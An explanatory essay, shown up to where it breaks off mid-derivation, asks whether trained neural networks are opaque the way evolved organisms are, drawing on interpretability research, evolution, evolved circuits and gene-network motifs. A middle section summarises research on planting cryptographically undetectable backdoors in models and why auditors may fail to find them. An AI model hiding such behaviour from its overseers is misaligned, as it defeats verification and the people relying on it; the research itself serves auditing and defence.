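# Are trained neural networks opaque in the way evolved organisms are?

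## The comparison between evolved and trained systems

Artificial neural networks run chatbots, image recognisers and most other current artificial intelligence, but their makers cannot explain in detail how they work. Biologists face a similar difficulty with living things. They can observe what a cell or a brain does and take it apart, yet they often cannot trace its behaviour to its parts. Some writers think the two difficulties share a cause, since nobody designed the insides of either organisms or networks, and infer that networks will be as hard to understand as organisms have been. Others answer that organisms are more orderly than this suggests, or that networks pose a different kind of problem because researchers can read and change every number in them. In this dispute, a system is opaque if people can observe its behaviour but cannot explain its inner workings well enough to predict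 what it will do in new conditions.

### Two processes that reward results

Natural selection acts on differences that organisms inherit. Take a gene variant that a fraction p of a population of microbes carries, and suppose that its carriers leave 1 + s offspring for every one that the other microbes leave. In the next generation the variant's share is

p′ = p(1 + s) / (1 + ps),

which is larger than p whenever s is above zero. A variant with a 1% advantage that starts out in one microbe in a thousand reaches half the population in about 700 generations. Mutation keeps supplying new variants, and the process goes on. The only term in the formula that separates one variant from another is s, the advantage in offspring. A variant may earn that advantage through a tidy mechanism or through a chemical accident that also disturbs half a dozen unrelated processes. If s is the same, the variant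 spreads at the same rate.

Over generations, selection alters the genome, an organism's complete DNA. Some stretches, called genes, encode proteins, the cell's molecular machines. Many other regions encode no protein, and biologists still struggle to understand the grammar of the whole genome, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Poetry Fan Who Taught an LLM to Read and Write DNA* (2025). Selection shapes brains less directly, because the genome directs the growth of a brain's network of nerve cells and experience keeps adjusting their connections throughout the animal's life.

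Gradient descent, the usual way to train an artificial neural network, works on numbers. The network consists of layers of simple units, which borrow the name "neurons" from nerve cells. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds up the products and passes the sum on through a simple cut-off rule. The weights determine what the network computes. A single modern language model, a network that learns from text to predict what comes next, has hundreds of billions of such adjustable numbers, writes Cal Jeffrey, in *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* (2026). The weights start at random values. A training program feeds in an example, expresses the error of the output as a single number L, and calculates for every weight w how L would change if that weight rose slightly. It then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers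 the error:

new w = w − η · ∂L/∂w,

where η sets the size of the step. After enough repetitions the network can translate or write code, and no person has chosen any individual weight. L does the job here that the number of offspring does in selection. In ordinary training it measures outputs, and a network gains nothing by arranging its insides so that people could follow them. Both processes are non-adversarial: they reward performance only, and no party tries to hide how the result works.

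Evolution and training also differ. Mutations arise without regard to whether they help, whereas the derivative ∂L/∂w of the loss L gives the direction in which to change each weight w to reduce the loss, and training computes it for every weight at once. Selection acts on a population of competing variants, while training usually adjusts one network. People also choose the loss function, whereas nobody chose the conditions under which animals evolved.

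Researchers once hoped to find neurons in trained networks that each stood for one thing, but most turned out to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping them. For example, a network with two neurons can represent three concepts as arrows of length 1 from the centre of a circle, 120 degrees apart. The neurons are the horizontal and vertical axes, and the first arrow lies along the horizontal axis. The test for a concept measures how far the network's current state points along that concept's arrow. If only the first concept is present, its test gives 1 and the other two give −½, which a cut-off at zero removes. If two concepts are present, their arrows add and the test for each gives only ½. If all three are present, the arrows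 cancel and every test gives 0. The scheme therefore works as long as the concepts seldom occur together, but the horizontal neuron responds to all three.

Overlap between concepts is one of several ways neurons can become polysemantic. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a research note on the Alignment Forum, lists others. For instance, if two concepts lie along the diagonals of a plane whose axes are two neurons, each neuron responds to both concepts even though they do not overlap. Researchers now dispute whether superposition is the right explanation for polysemantic neurons in real networks.

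### "Grown, not built"

Systems that come about this way are usually called "grown". Dario Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), credits the phrase to Chris Olah, with whom he co-founded the AI company Anthropic, and likens training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. A gardener supplies water, sunlight and a trellis, and a developer supplies the network's general layout, the data and the training algorithm, but neither determines the exact structure that results. A month later, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) wrote in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, "Neural networks aren't built; they're grown." Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI made with present methods would kill everyone, titled the second chapter of their book "Grown, Not Crafted", according to its online supplement, *Resources for Chapter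 2*. From there the phrase reached Lawfare, which covers law and security policy. *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review in Understanding AI, rejects the book's conclusion but accepts its case that the complexity of the models and the way developers train them keep people from designing predictable ones. By October 2026, the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional was calling the plant comparison a truism, while agreeing that it was true.

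Researchers have begun to describe their own work as a kind of biology. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) argue that simple training algorithms produce complicated mechanisms, much as the simple principles of evolution produce intricate organisms. They compare their tools to a microscope and the concepts they find inside the model to cells, though they warn against taking the cell comparison too literally. The researchers gained satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried with these tools. Joshua Batson, a member of the group, told MIT Technology Review in January 2026 that the work was "very much a biological type of analysis" and unlike mathematics or physics. Ayonrinde and Jaburi speak of approaching networks as naturalists would.

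The wide use of the phrase is weaker evidence than it looks, because Amodei, Olah, Batson and Lindsey, who account for much of it, share an employer. "Grown" also describes how a network comes about, not how hard it is to understand afterwards. Hyperdimensional points out that people built steam engines by hand and for a long time knew only that they worked, until thermodynamics explained why. Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, even sees growth as a reason for hope. He thinks a neuron that looks like a jumble can make sense to someone who follows the order in which the network learned its parts.

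### Predicting, explaining and verifying

"Understanding" a system can mean at least three things, and an argument that one of them is unattainable may not apply to the others. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that hires an outside firm to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The bank's position illustrates the differences between the three.

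The bank can predict the network's behaviour without looking inside it. It runs the network on past applications that the firm never saw, counts the mistakes, and expects about the same rate among similar applicants in future. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare this kind of prediction to an oracle's, which people believe because of its track record, since the oracle gives no reasons. The track record is a useful guide as long as new cases resemble the old ones. Much useful science already relies on such predictions. Protein language models, which learn from large collections of protein sequences, can pick out promising drug targets, although "we don't really understand what's happening inside the black box", as Onkar Singh Gujral of MIT says in IBM's *AI starts to explain itself in drug discovery labs*.

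To explain the network, the bank would have to say what its parts do and how they produce the decisions. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that attempts this kind of reverse engineering on trained networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a strict standard for such an explanation, which must match the values the network computes at each layer on the way to its answer, because different procedures can give identical outputs. Suppose the network refuses people from certain postcodes, and in the bank's records those are exactly the people with low incomes. The explanation "it refuses people with low incomes" would fit every past decision but would be wrong if a wealthy applicant gave one of those addresses.

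Verification means establishing that a system has, or lacks, a stated property, including in conditions that nobody has tested. The bank might want to know that no applicant can turn a refusal into an approval by changing the last digits of the sum requested. A sample of past applications cannot establish this, because the claim covers every possible application. A partial explanation of the system may not establish it either. When Cammarata argued in October 2026 that most neurons are far more readable than people had thought, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that a complete picture would still be hard to guarantee. According to the Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, he worried that a neuron with one plain meaning could serve a quite different and harmful purpose in combination with another neuron.

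People can verify, understand or predict a system without doing all three. An engineer can verify a very small network by trying every input, without knowing how it works. People can also understand a process in principle and still fail to predict its results in detail; Amodei's examples include snowflakes, economies and the development of the human brain. His main worry about present AI models is the lack of verification. Because developers cannot see why a model acts as it does, they cannot foresee harmful behaviour that nobody intended, and they struggle to rule it out.

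### Hidden behaviour with and without a hider

There are definite mathematical results about verification, but only for a special case. Suppose the outside firm in the bank example is dishonest and delivers a network with a backdoor, a concealed mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key alter an application very slightly and get whatever decision they want. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether the bank could find out. With "black-box" access, the bank can only submit applications and look at the answers. With "white-box" access, which is stronger, it has a complete description of the network, including its weights. A backdoor is undetectable under either kind of access if no efficient algorithm with that access can tell the tampered network from one that an honest firm would have trained.

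Under standard cryptographic assumptions, they prove that a dishonest trainer can plant a black-box undetectable backdoor in any model. They prove white-box undetectability for certain simple kinds of network, which have little in common with a modern language model. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends white-box undetectability to a large class of deep networks, again with a dishonest trainer.

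This is a serious problem for certification, because an auditor might confirm that a network behaves exactly like one that resists tampering even though every input to it can be slightly altered to produce the wrong answer. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted source must assume the risk of a backdoor. The proofs also show that someone who holds all the weights cannot always check what a network will do, even in principle, if "in principle" means with a feasible amount of computation.

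But the proofs assume that someone deliberately uses cryptography to hide the behaviour. Ordinary training involves no such person, and gradient descent would be unlikely to produce cryptographically hidden behaviour by chance. The results therefore leave open whether an examiner could explain and verify an honestly trained network from its weights. No comparable theorem covers that case, so people look for evidence in systems that arose without anyone hiding their workings and that investigators have long studied, such as genomes and brains.

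### The argument and where its critics attack it

The grouping itself is a few years old. In December 2023 Scott Alexander, in *Open Thread 305*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gathered readers' comments that likened neural networks to polygenic traits, which many genes each influence slightly, and to signalling pathways in cells. He suggested that AIs, the genome and those pathways were all evolved systems that scientists had so far failed to understand, and asked for a longer treatment by someone who knew the subject. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

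1. Natural selection produced genomes and brains without anyone hiding how they work.
2. Genomes and brains have resisted reverse engineering.
3. Training by gradient descent resembles natural selection in the respects that matter.
4. So people should expect trained networks to resist reverse engineering too.

The conclusion is a forecast based on a few similar cases, so it can be reasonable and still turn out false. It is also about explanation, and it applies to the auditor's problem only if we assume that people cannot verify what they cannot explain.

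Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. Living things conceal much from predators, prey and immune systems, but they did not evolve to conceal anything from biologists. Critics of the second premise think that evolved systems follow understandable rules, and that biology has progressed slowly more because of missing data or poor methods than because those systems are disordered. Findings from complete genomes and complete wiring diagrams of brains bear directly on this dispute.

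On the third premise, *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, in the supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues for the resemblance on the grounds that gradient descent amplifies whatever mechanism most easily improves the measured behaviour, whether or not the programmer wanted it. *Selective Breeding as an Alternate Analogy for Gradient Descent*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that training a model for a particular task is closer to selective breeding than to natural selection. This distinction matters a good deal for Yudkowsky and Soares's question of whether developers get the goals they train for, but it seems to matter less for opacity. Dog breeders choose which traits they want but still select on what shows from the outside, and nobody has found the genomes of pedigree dogs easier to interpret than those of wolves.

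A different reply grants all three premises but denies that the fourth follows. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, the Stanford linguist Christopher Potts says that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people designed and built, so on the face of it they should be much easier to understand. Hyperdimensional makes the related point that researchers have perfect information about a network's internal workings, which biologists never have about an organism. Olah offers a rival comparison in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), likening a network's weights to a compiled computer program, the machine-readable file that remains once the programmer's notes and variable names are gone. Such files can be enormous, but engineers often work them out eventually. Olah expects networks to be at least as hard to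 understand. He names polysemantic neurons as a particular obstacle, because an engineer who cannot divide a program's memory into separate variables would struggle to understand the program.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that researchers know every weight exactly, can repeat any experiment perfectly and can intervene at any point, but they find this less reassuring because trained networks remain hard to understand. Neuroscientists have tested whether full access is enough by applying their own methods to a microprocessor whose workings engineers already knew.

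## The case that selection without a designer produces opacity

The forecast that trained networks will resist reverse engineering depends on the claim that something about an undesigned process makes its products hard to understand. Otherwise, the fact that organisms and networks both lack a designer gives the forecast little support. Possible causes appear in a biologist's 1977 lecture, essays by neuroscientists who compare brains with image classifiers, and polemics against mechanistic interpretability. Not all of these writers had opacity in mind, and some of their points bear on it only with further argument.

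### Only results count

Engineers usually know what a part is for before they add it to a machine. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page of their book's online supplement, they write that Deep Blue's engineers could have fully explained what every number in it meant, because they would not have added a part without knowing what it did. Selection and gradient descent, by contrast, favor any part that improves the result, whether or not anyone could explain why it does.

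Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) make a similar argument in *Direct-fit to nature*. They argue that brains and artificial networks, like evolution, fit themselves to the world by repeated adjustment, without any model of the causes at work in it. In their view, researchers then read elegant design principles into the products of "mindless" optimisation in a structured world. They blame this partly on habits in their own field, neuroscience, where an experiment that varies a single feature, such as the spacing of the stripes in an image, tends to recover the feature that the experimenter put there.

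Scoring by results cannot fully explain opacity, however. Fitting a straight line to data also lets an error score choose the slope, yet the slope is easy to interpret. Deep Blue's builders tuned some of its values automatically against recorded games, but they still knew what those values meant because people had chosen the feature each one would weigh. Whether such scoring produces an opaque system depends on how the process reaches its results and on how much there is to learn.

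### Every change starts from what is already there

The best-known account of how selection reaches its results is the geneticist François Jacob's *Evolution and Tinkering* (1977). Jacob compares selection to a tinkerer who uses whatever is at hand, such as a broken chair to make a radio cabinet, rather than to an engineer who works from a plan with materials and tools made for the purpose. On the account he follows, lungs began in freshwater fish that lived in stagnant pools and swallowed air. Their gullets absorbed a little oxygen through the wall, fish with a larger gullet surface did better, and the gullet wall formed pouches that later became lungs.

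Eyes show how much the history matters. Octopuses and vertebrates each evolved an eye with a lens, and the two eyes work in almost the same way, but the light-sensitive cells point towards the light in an octopus and away from it in a vertebrate. Someone who knew only optics could predict that a good eye would have a lens, but would have to dissect an eye or know its ancestry to learn which way the cells face. Engineers can often guess the layout of an unfamiliar machine by asking how they would have solved the problem, but such guesses are unreliable for something produced by tinkering.

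This links tinkering to opacity, though Jacob drew other conclusions. He was writing about imperfection and accident, such as why a bee dies when it stings and why life on another planet would not look like us. He thought organisms could be explained. The components of a system can explain its properties, he says, even though nobody could have deduced those properties from the components in advance. Most neuroscientists now reject one of his main examples, which describes the human brain as a new cortex on top of an old emotional one, like a jet engine on a horse cart.

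Gradient descent shares evolution's main handicap, since each step adjusts the weights that earlier steps produced. Hyperdimensional, explaining Cammarata's view, gives the example of a neuron that first responds to the letters "iy", as in "diy", and later to the phrase "do it yourself", which does not contain them. Someone who saw only the finished neuron might well see no connection. But researchers can save a copy of a network at every stage of training and see how the second response developed from the first, whereas palaeontologists have only scattered fossils. So trained networks, like organisms, are products of their history, but that history is much easier to recover for networks.

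### One part does several jobs

Jacob comes closest to the subject of opacity when he writes about proteins. Blood clotting, inflammation and the complement system, which helps the body fight microbes, each depend on about ten proteins that act in sequence. The first cuts the second at a particular point, a fragment of the second cuts the third, and so on. The three chains also affect one another, because a fragment from one can switch on a step in another or act in some unrelated process. If the chains were separate, an investigator would have 135 pairs of proteins to check, 45 in each chain. If any of the thirty proteins may affect any other, there are 435 pairs and 4,060 combinations of three. Jacob writes that biologists generally cannot predict or even guess the nature of the signalling molecules that arise in this way. They have to detect, purify and analyse them.

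Jacob also explains why selection produces so much reuse. The chance that a working protein will arise from a random string of its building blocks is practically zero. But cells often copy an existing gene by accident, and later mutations can give the spare copy a new function. If the superposition hypothesis is right, networks have their own reason for reuse. Geneticists call a gene pleiotropic when it affects several traits, and interpretability researchers call a neuron polysemantic when it responds to several unrelated features. In either case, ablation (removing a part to see what changes) disturbs several functions at once, which makes it hard to say what the part was for.

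Jacob hoped that the difficulty would ease as biologists worked out more protein structures, and it did for clotting. Reuse slowed the study of this system of a few dozen proteins but didn't prevent it. Medical textbooks now chart the clotting sequence protein by protein, and doctors prescribe drugs that block a single step.

### Tangled solutions score as well as neat ones

Hasson and colleagues use a problem with a known simple solution to show that a complicated solution can score just as well. They trained a small network to predict the height of a sine wave from 10,000 points scattered around it, with horizontal positions between −5 and 5. A sine formula with one adjustable number would have been enough, but the network had 902 neurons and about 180,600 weights. It predicted new points from the same range as well as the formula did. Outside that range, as far as −15 and 15, its predictions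 failed to follow the wave. Training could not have favoured the formula, because the two agreed across the range used for training.

That result bears on opacity, which concerns behaviour in new conditions. An investigator who tested the network only between −5 and 5 would reasonably conclude that it had learned the sine function, and would predict the wrong behaviour at 10. Hasson and colleagues nevertheless defend the network. When they extended the data to the full range and made it follow an arbitrary path outside the original zone, the same network fitted all of it and the sine formula no longer applied. They think most of the world resembles the arbitrary path more than the sine wave.

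Biologists call it degeneracy when structurally different mechanisms produce the same behaviour. It also occurs in simulated evolution. In *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking* (1999), Randall Beer, Hillel Chiel and John Gallagher evolved networks of three, four or five neurons to drive the leg of a simulated walking animal. The networks varied widely in their connections and in the properties of their neurons, because many different settings could produce good walking. The researchers could still describe the best of them in a common way, as groups of neurons that push one another out of a stable state in turn. But they saw no compelling reason to expect that larger networks would divide neatly into parts with separate functions.

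A blind process will tend to produce tangled solutions, however, only if they are easier to reach than neat ones as well as equally good. Training sometimes finds a neat solution instead. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes "grokking", in which training continues long after a network has memorised its examples, and the network then abruptly begins to answer new cases correctly. Its internal complexity usually falls at the same time, as if it had replaced the memorised examples with something more compact. Researchers first saw this effect in small networks that learned exact arithmetical rules, so it shows that training can find a neat solution where one exists. It is weaker evidence about tasks such as conversation, for which nobody knows whether a neat solution exists.

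### A short description may not exist

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) gives an influential version of the argument that some systems are too rich to describe briefly. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects, and training then sets millions of weights. Students learn to understand the code, but Lillicrap and Kording say that nobody can explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog except by pointing to the weights and the arithmetic. They conclude that people have so far meaningfully understood only things they can express compactly.

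Two games illustrate the idea. Noughts and crosses allows 255,168 games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Go allows perhaps 10^1600 reasonable games, assuming 800 moves with about 100 choices at each, and no one has found a compact way to judge a position. Even a rule that excluded half of those games would leave about 10^1599.7. The rules of good play in Go also form what statisticians call a heavy tail, so however many a student has learned, the rest together still matter a good deal.

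The number of possible games is not enough to support this argument. In the game of Nim, players take counters from heaps, which can be as many and as large as anyone likes, yet the complete winning strategy that the mathematician Charles Bouton published in 1901 fits on a postcard. Lillicrap and Kording need a domain that is irregular as well as large, and their example is balloons. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them, and that the ones in a famous song are red. No general principle yields these facts. People know roughly 30,000 categories of objects, with similar miscellaneous facts about each, and more than a megabyte of information about their own language. A network that performs as well as a person must hold a comparable amount, which it can get only from the world. Attempts to shrink networks support this conclusion. Networks trained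 on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, could not readily be reduced below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller versions were no easier for a person to understand.

Lillicrap and Kording extend the argument to the brain, which also stores what it learns by adjusting connections. They argue that complicated behaviour has no middle level of description of the kind neuroscientists sometimes hope for, comparable to the temperature and pressure that summarise the motion of atoms in a gas. Those summaries work because the atoms are interchangeable and quickly lose any trace of their past, whereas each nerve cell may be unique and carry traces of the animal's whole life. They therefore advise neuroscientists to study how brains develop and learn, because the rules for those processes may be short even if a description of the resulting brain is not.

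Lillicrap and Kording show that a complete account of a capable network would be long, but a long account can still be readable. An encyclopaedia is incompressible in the same sense, since nobody can derive its entry on balloons from its other entries, but a reader can quickly learn how it is organised and look up any article. If researchers can locate a network's facts one at a time, the length of the full list hardly matters. Incompressible facts make a network opaque only if the machinery that stores and uses them is just as irregular, and Lillicrap and Kording have little evidence on that point beyond the failures of the methods available in 2019. They write that someone may yet find an intermediate language for describing trained networks, though they also consider that this may be impossible and suggest looking for ways to prove it. They add that a network trained on ImageNet must be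 far easier to understand than a brain, because researchers have full access to it.

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott make a related argument against mechanistic interpretability. They doubt that anyone could distil into a paragraph the behaviour of an advanced model whose weights fill terabytes. If someone could, the model could probably have been far smaller. They add that any explanation short enough to grasp would leave out the rare cases that no simple rule gets right, and those are often the cases in which a system does harm.

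A paragraph is a strange standard, though. Nobody could explain an operating system in a paragraph either, and engineers manage with many pages, each short enough to follow. The point about rare cases is harder to answer, because a summary that omits them would fail the auditor who most needs it. Hendrycks and Hiscott still think people can learn something about the insides of networks. They recommend working from the top down, studying patterns of activity across many neurons, as meteorologists study the weather without tracing every molecule. Their argument doesn't depend on natural selection. They compare AI models with the weather, biology and human psychology, all complex systems. If complexity prevents explanation, it would also prevent people from explaining an equally complex machine designed by hand.

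Jessica Thompson's *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* (2021) replies directly to Lillicrap and Kording. She distinguishes an explanation's truth from its intelligibility, meaning whether particular scientists can use it. Intelligibility depends on their skills and tools and changes over time, so a theory that one generation cannot understand may be intelligible to the next. She also warns that preferring short theories may lead researchers away from true ones, since the true explanation of some brain functions may be complicated. Still, she accepts that an explanation must be intelligible to someone to have any impact.

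People who accept that there is a limit to understanding also disagree about whether it applies only to humans or to any mind. According to the review in Understanding AI, Yudkowsky and Soares's book raises the possibility that a superhuman AI "cracks the secret of DNA" and invents new forms of life. The book thus treats DNA as a code that humans have failed to master but a better mind could. The reviewer suspects that the difference between grown and crafted systems goes deeper, and that some systems, including living organisms, are too complex for anyone ever to understand fully. Lillicrap and Kording leave both possibilities open.

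### Evolution had adversaries

All five proposed causes operate without anyone trying to hide anything. But organisms evolved among adversaries that gained by controlling them. If defences against such control account for much of the opacity of brains and genomes, we can learn less about networks by comparing them with organisms, because ordinary training has nothing like those defences.

In *Invisible Designers* (2019), the evolutionary psychologist Marco Del Giudice argues that selection has made brains opaque. Many parasites change the behaviour of their hosts. One fungus makes an infected ant climb a plant and clamp its jaws on it before dying, which puts the fungus in a good place to spread its spores. A parasite that can produce or block one of the host's signalling chemicals can exploit any nervous system in which that chemical has a simple and reliable effect. Del Giudice therefore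 expects selection to have favoured brains that are hard to manipulate, and he describes four kinds of possible defence. A host can restrict access to the brain, make manipulation take more of the parasite's resources, make its internal signals more complex, or make its behaviour more robust when something interferes with the signals. For example, if a hormone works only when released in a particular rhythm, a parasite that floods the blood with it will not get the response it needs.

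Defences of this kind would hinder neuroscientists as well as parasites. A researcher who gives an animal a drug to learn what one chemical does interferes with the brain much as a parasite would, and if the brain compensates, the results will be confusing. Del Giudice suggests that many features of the brain will stay poorly understood until scientists take parasites into account. His proposal is still mostly a research programme. He offers possible examples of each defence, but most of the features he discusses could also have evolved for other reasons, such as saving energy or coping with injury.

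The evidence for conflict inside the genome is firmer. A gene normally has an even chance of reaching each offspring, but some genes raise their own odds. Fruit flies carry one, called Segregation Distorter, that disables sperm lacking it and so reaches nearly all of a male's offspring. Other genes have evolved to suppress it. Selection can also favour opposite effects in genes inherited from the father and the mother. Tom Moore and David Haig, in *Genomic imprinting in mammalian development* (1991), use this conflict to explain why some genes are active only when they come from the father and others only when they come from the mother. In mice, the father's copy of one gene makes a growth factor that enlarges the fetus, to the mother's detriment, while a gene active only from the mother's side makes a protein that removes the same growth factor. A biologist who assumed that all of an organism's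 parts served one purpose would struggle to explain why it makes the growth factor and removes it at the same time.

The first premise of the argument needs a correction, because some of the complexity of genomes and brains comes from contests in which being hard to control was an advantage. We don't know how much, since we have no organisms without parasites or internal conflict to compare. Artificial evolution experiments can provide cases without such contests.

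### A circuit that evolved on a chip

In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used selection to design an electronic circuit, which he described in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (1996). He used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip made up of small cells whose functions and connections depend on a string of bits that the user loads into it. The circuit was limited to a ten-by-ten corner of the chip. It had to distinguish a square wave that repeated 1,000 times a second from one that repeated 10,000 times a second, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at 0 for the other. An engineer would normally time the waves against a clock, but Thompson provided none. Each cell passed on a signal in a few billionths of a second, and the slower wave took a thousandth of a second to repeat, so there seemed to be no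 good way to measure it with a hundred cells.

Thompson began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits, 18 bits for each cell. A computer loaded each string into the real chip, fed the circuit five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored it on the difference between its average output voltages for the two tones. Strings with higher scores were more likely to contribute to the next generation, which the computer made by recombining pairs of strings and flipping a few bits at random. After 5,000 generations, which took two to three weeks, the circuit separated the tones perfectly.

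To find out which cells the circuit needed, Thompson fixed the outputs of cells at constant values and kept every change that did not worsen performance. About two-thirds of the hundred cells were unnecessary. The rest included several cells with no chain of connections to the output. According to the circuit diagram, these cells could not affect the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed their values. They must have acted through some physical side effect, such as the shared power supply or electromagnetic coupling between neighbouring cells. The circuit also depended on its surroundings. When Thompson loaded the same string into another part of the same chip, the score dropped by about 7%, though 100 more generations restored it. The circuit worked reliably only over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius in which it had evolved.

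Thompson and his colleague Paul Layzell returned to the circuit in *Analysis of Unconventional Evolved Electronics* (1999). They simulated it, measured its power consumption and brought internal signals out to the chip's pins, although this last procedure sometimes changed the circuit's behaviour. They found several loops of cells that fed signals back into themselves while the input was low but stopped during each pulse, when the input was high. Within about 200 billionths of a second after the pulse ended, the circuit's state already reflected how long the pulse had lasted. Thompson and Layzell could not discover how the circuit kept track of the time, because every measurement indicated that it was inactive throughout the pulse.

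No part of this experiment benefited from being obscure, yet selecting on one score for one output produced a circuit that its own creator could not fully explain. This is good evidence that opacity can arise without adversaries, but weaker evidence that trained neural networks will be opaque. The circuit was hard to explain largely because selection had exploited physical effects that the diagram left out and that instruments could not easily measure. In that respect the FPGA is more like a brain than a language model, since researchers can read the numbers in a trained network without disturbing them, and a neuron with no path to the output cannot affect it.

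### Fourteen neurons with full access

The evolved agents of Randall Beer, one of the researchers behind the walking networks, remove that complication, because they exist only as equations in a computer. In *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (2003) he analyses an agent that moves left and right along the bottom of a simulated space while objects fall towards it. The agent has to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It has seven sensory neurons, five neurons in the middle that all connect to one another, and two that control its movement. Each neuron i has a state y, which changes over time according to an equation of the form

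τᵢ · dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ,

where τᵢ sets how quickly the neuron responds, wⱼᵢ is the weight of the connection from neuron j, θⱼ is a fixed offset, Iᵢ is any input from the sensors, and σ squeezes its argument into the range from 0 to 1. Artificial selection chose the weights, offsets and response times, and it scored only how well the agent caught and avoided.

Beer knew every one of these numbers exactly, and he could rerun any trial and put any neuron into any state. He still began much as a psychologist would, by watching the agent's behaviour. It moved to centre a falling object, then swept back and forth beneath it before settling on a response. Beer gave it objects midway between a circle and a diamond to find the boundary between its two categories, and swapped one shape for the other during the fall to find out when its response became fixed. He then turned to the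 mathematics. He analysed the agent and its surroundings as a single system, then how the two acted on each other, and finally how the individual neurons produced the agent's side of that interaction.

This work let Beer explain the behaviour and make predictions that further trials could test. But the account takes up 35 journal pages for 14 neurons, and much of it concerns how the agent moves relative to the object, which examining the weights alone would not have revealed. Even with complete access and no adversary, a system produced by selection was opaque at first and took hard work to explain. If that work grew in proportion to size, an analysis like Beer's would be hopeless for a large language model, at least for people working by hand. The work might grow much more slowly if large systems reuse a few mechanisms, as the recurring wiring patterns that biologists call network motifs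 suggest cells do.

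## The case that evolved systems follow readable rules

Uri Alon, a biologist at the Weizmann Institute of Science, thinks people can understand cells because cells reuse a few mechanisms. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, quotes Alon's textbook in *Book Review* (2019). Alon agrees with Jacob that evolution works by random tinkering, but adds that it "converges again and again onto a defined set of circuit elements". His main evidence comes from gene regulatory networks, the sets of genes and proteins that switch one another on and off in a cell.

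### Patterns more common than chance

The gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* can make about 4,500 proteins but needs different ones at different times. It makes the machinery for digesting lactose only when lactose is plentiful and glucose is scarce. About 300 of its proteins, called transcription factors, control which ones it makes. Each responds to some condition, such as starvation or damaged DNA, and raises or lowers the rate at which the cell reads particular genes. Some of those genes encode other transcription factors, so the system forms a network, which biologists draw with an arrow from each regulator to what it regulates.

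Shen-Orr, Alon and colleagues (2002), in *Network motifs in the transcriptional regulation network of Escherichia coli*, assembled such a diagram from published experiments. It had 116 transcription factors, 424 operons (groups of neighbouring genes that the cell reads together) and 577 arrows. The researchers wanted to know whether any small wiring pattern occurred more often than expected by chance.

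To test whether a pattern was more common than chance would produce, Alon's group generated 1,000 randomised networks in which every operon kept the same number of incoming and outgoing arrows. Keeping these counts matters because an operon with many arrows will take part in many patterns however the network is wired. One way to do this is to pick two arrows, from A to B and from C to D, and swap their targets, so that they run from A to D and from C to B. After enough swaps, the wiring is random except for the counts. If a pattern is far more common in the real network than in the randomised ones, the counts cannot explain it, and the group calls it a network motif.

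Among patterns of three operons, only the feed-forward loop passed the test. In this loop, a transcription factor X regulates a second one, Y, and both regulate an operon Z. The loop is coherent if X's direct effect on Z has the same sign as its indirect effect through Y. The real network contained 34 coherent loops, while the randomised networks contained an average of 4.4 (standard deviation 3). The group also found two larger motifs. In a single-input module, one transcription factor alone controls a set of operons. In a dense overlapping regulon, several transcription factors jointly control a set of operons, usually with a different combination for each operon. The researchers could redraw the network compactly by using one symbol for each motif. The motifs remained highly significant when the researchers removed or rearranged a quarter of the arrows at random, which matters because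 biologists did not know all the real connections.

Biologists have since reported the same motifs in yeast, plants and animals. Lecuit (2025) still teaches them as part of the logic of living systems in *A logic view of information processing*, a lecture at the Collège de France.

### How one motif works

A pattern can be common without doing anything useful. Alon's group used equations to work out what the coherent feed-forward loop could do, then measured whether it did this in living cells.

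Suppose that X and Y are both activators and that the cell makes Z only when both are active, a rule that engineers call AND logic. A signal arrives and activates X at once. X then starts the production of Y, which accumulates while the cell also removes it, by breaking it down and by diluting it through growth. If a is the removal rate and Y stands for the steady level that the protein finally reaches, its level after time t is

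y(t) = Y(1 − e^(−at)).

Production of Z begins when y reaches a threshold K. Setting y(t) equal to K and solving for t gives the delay:

delay = (1/a) ln[1/(1 − K/Y)].

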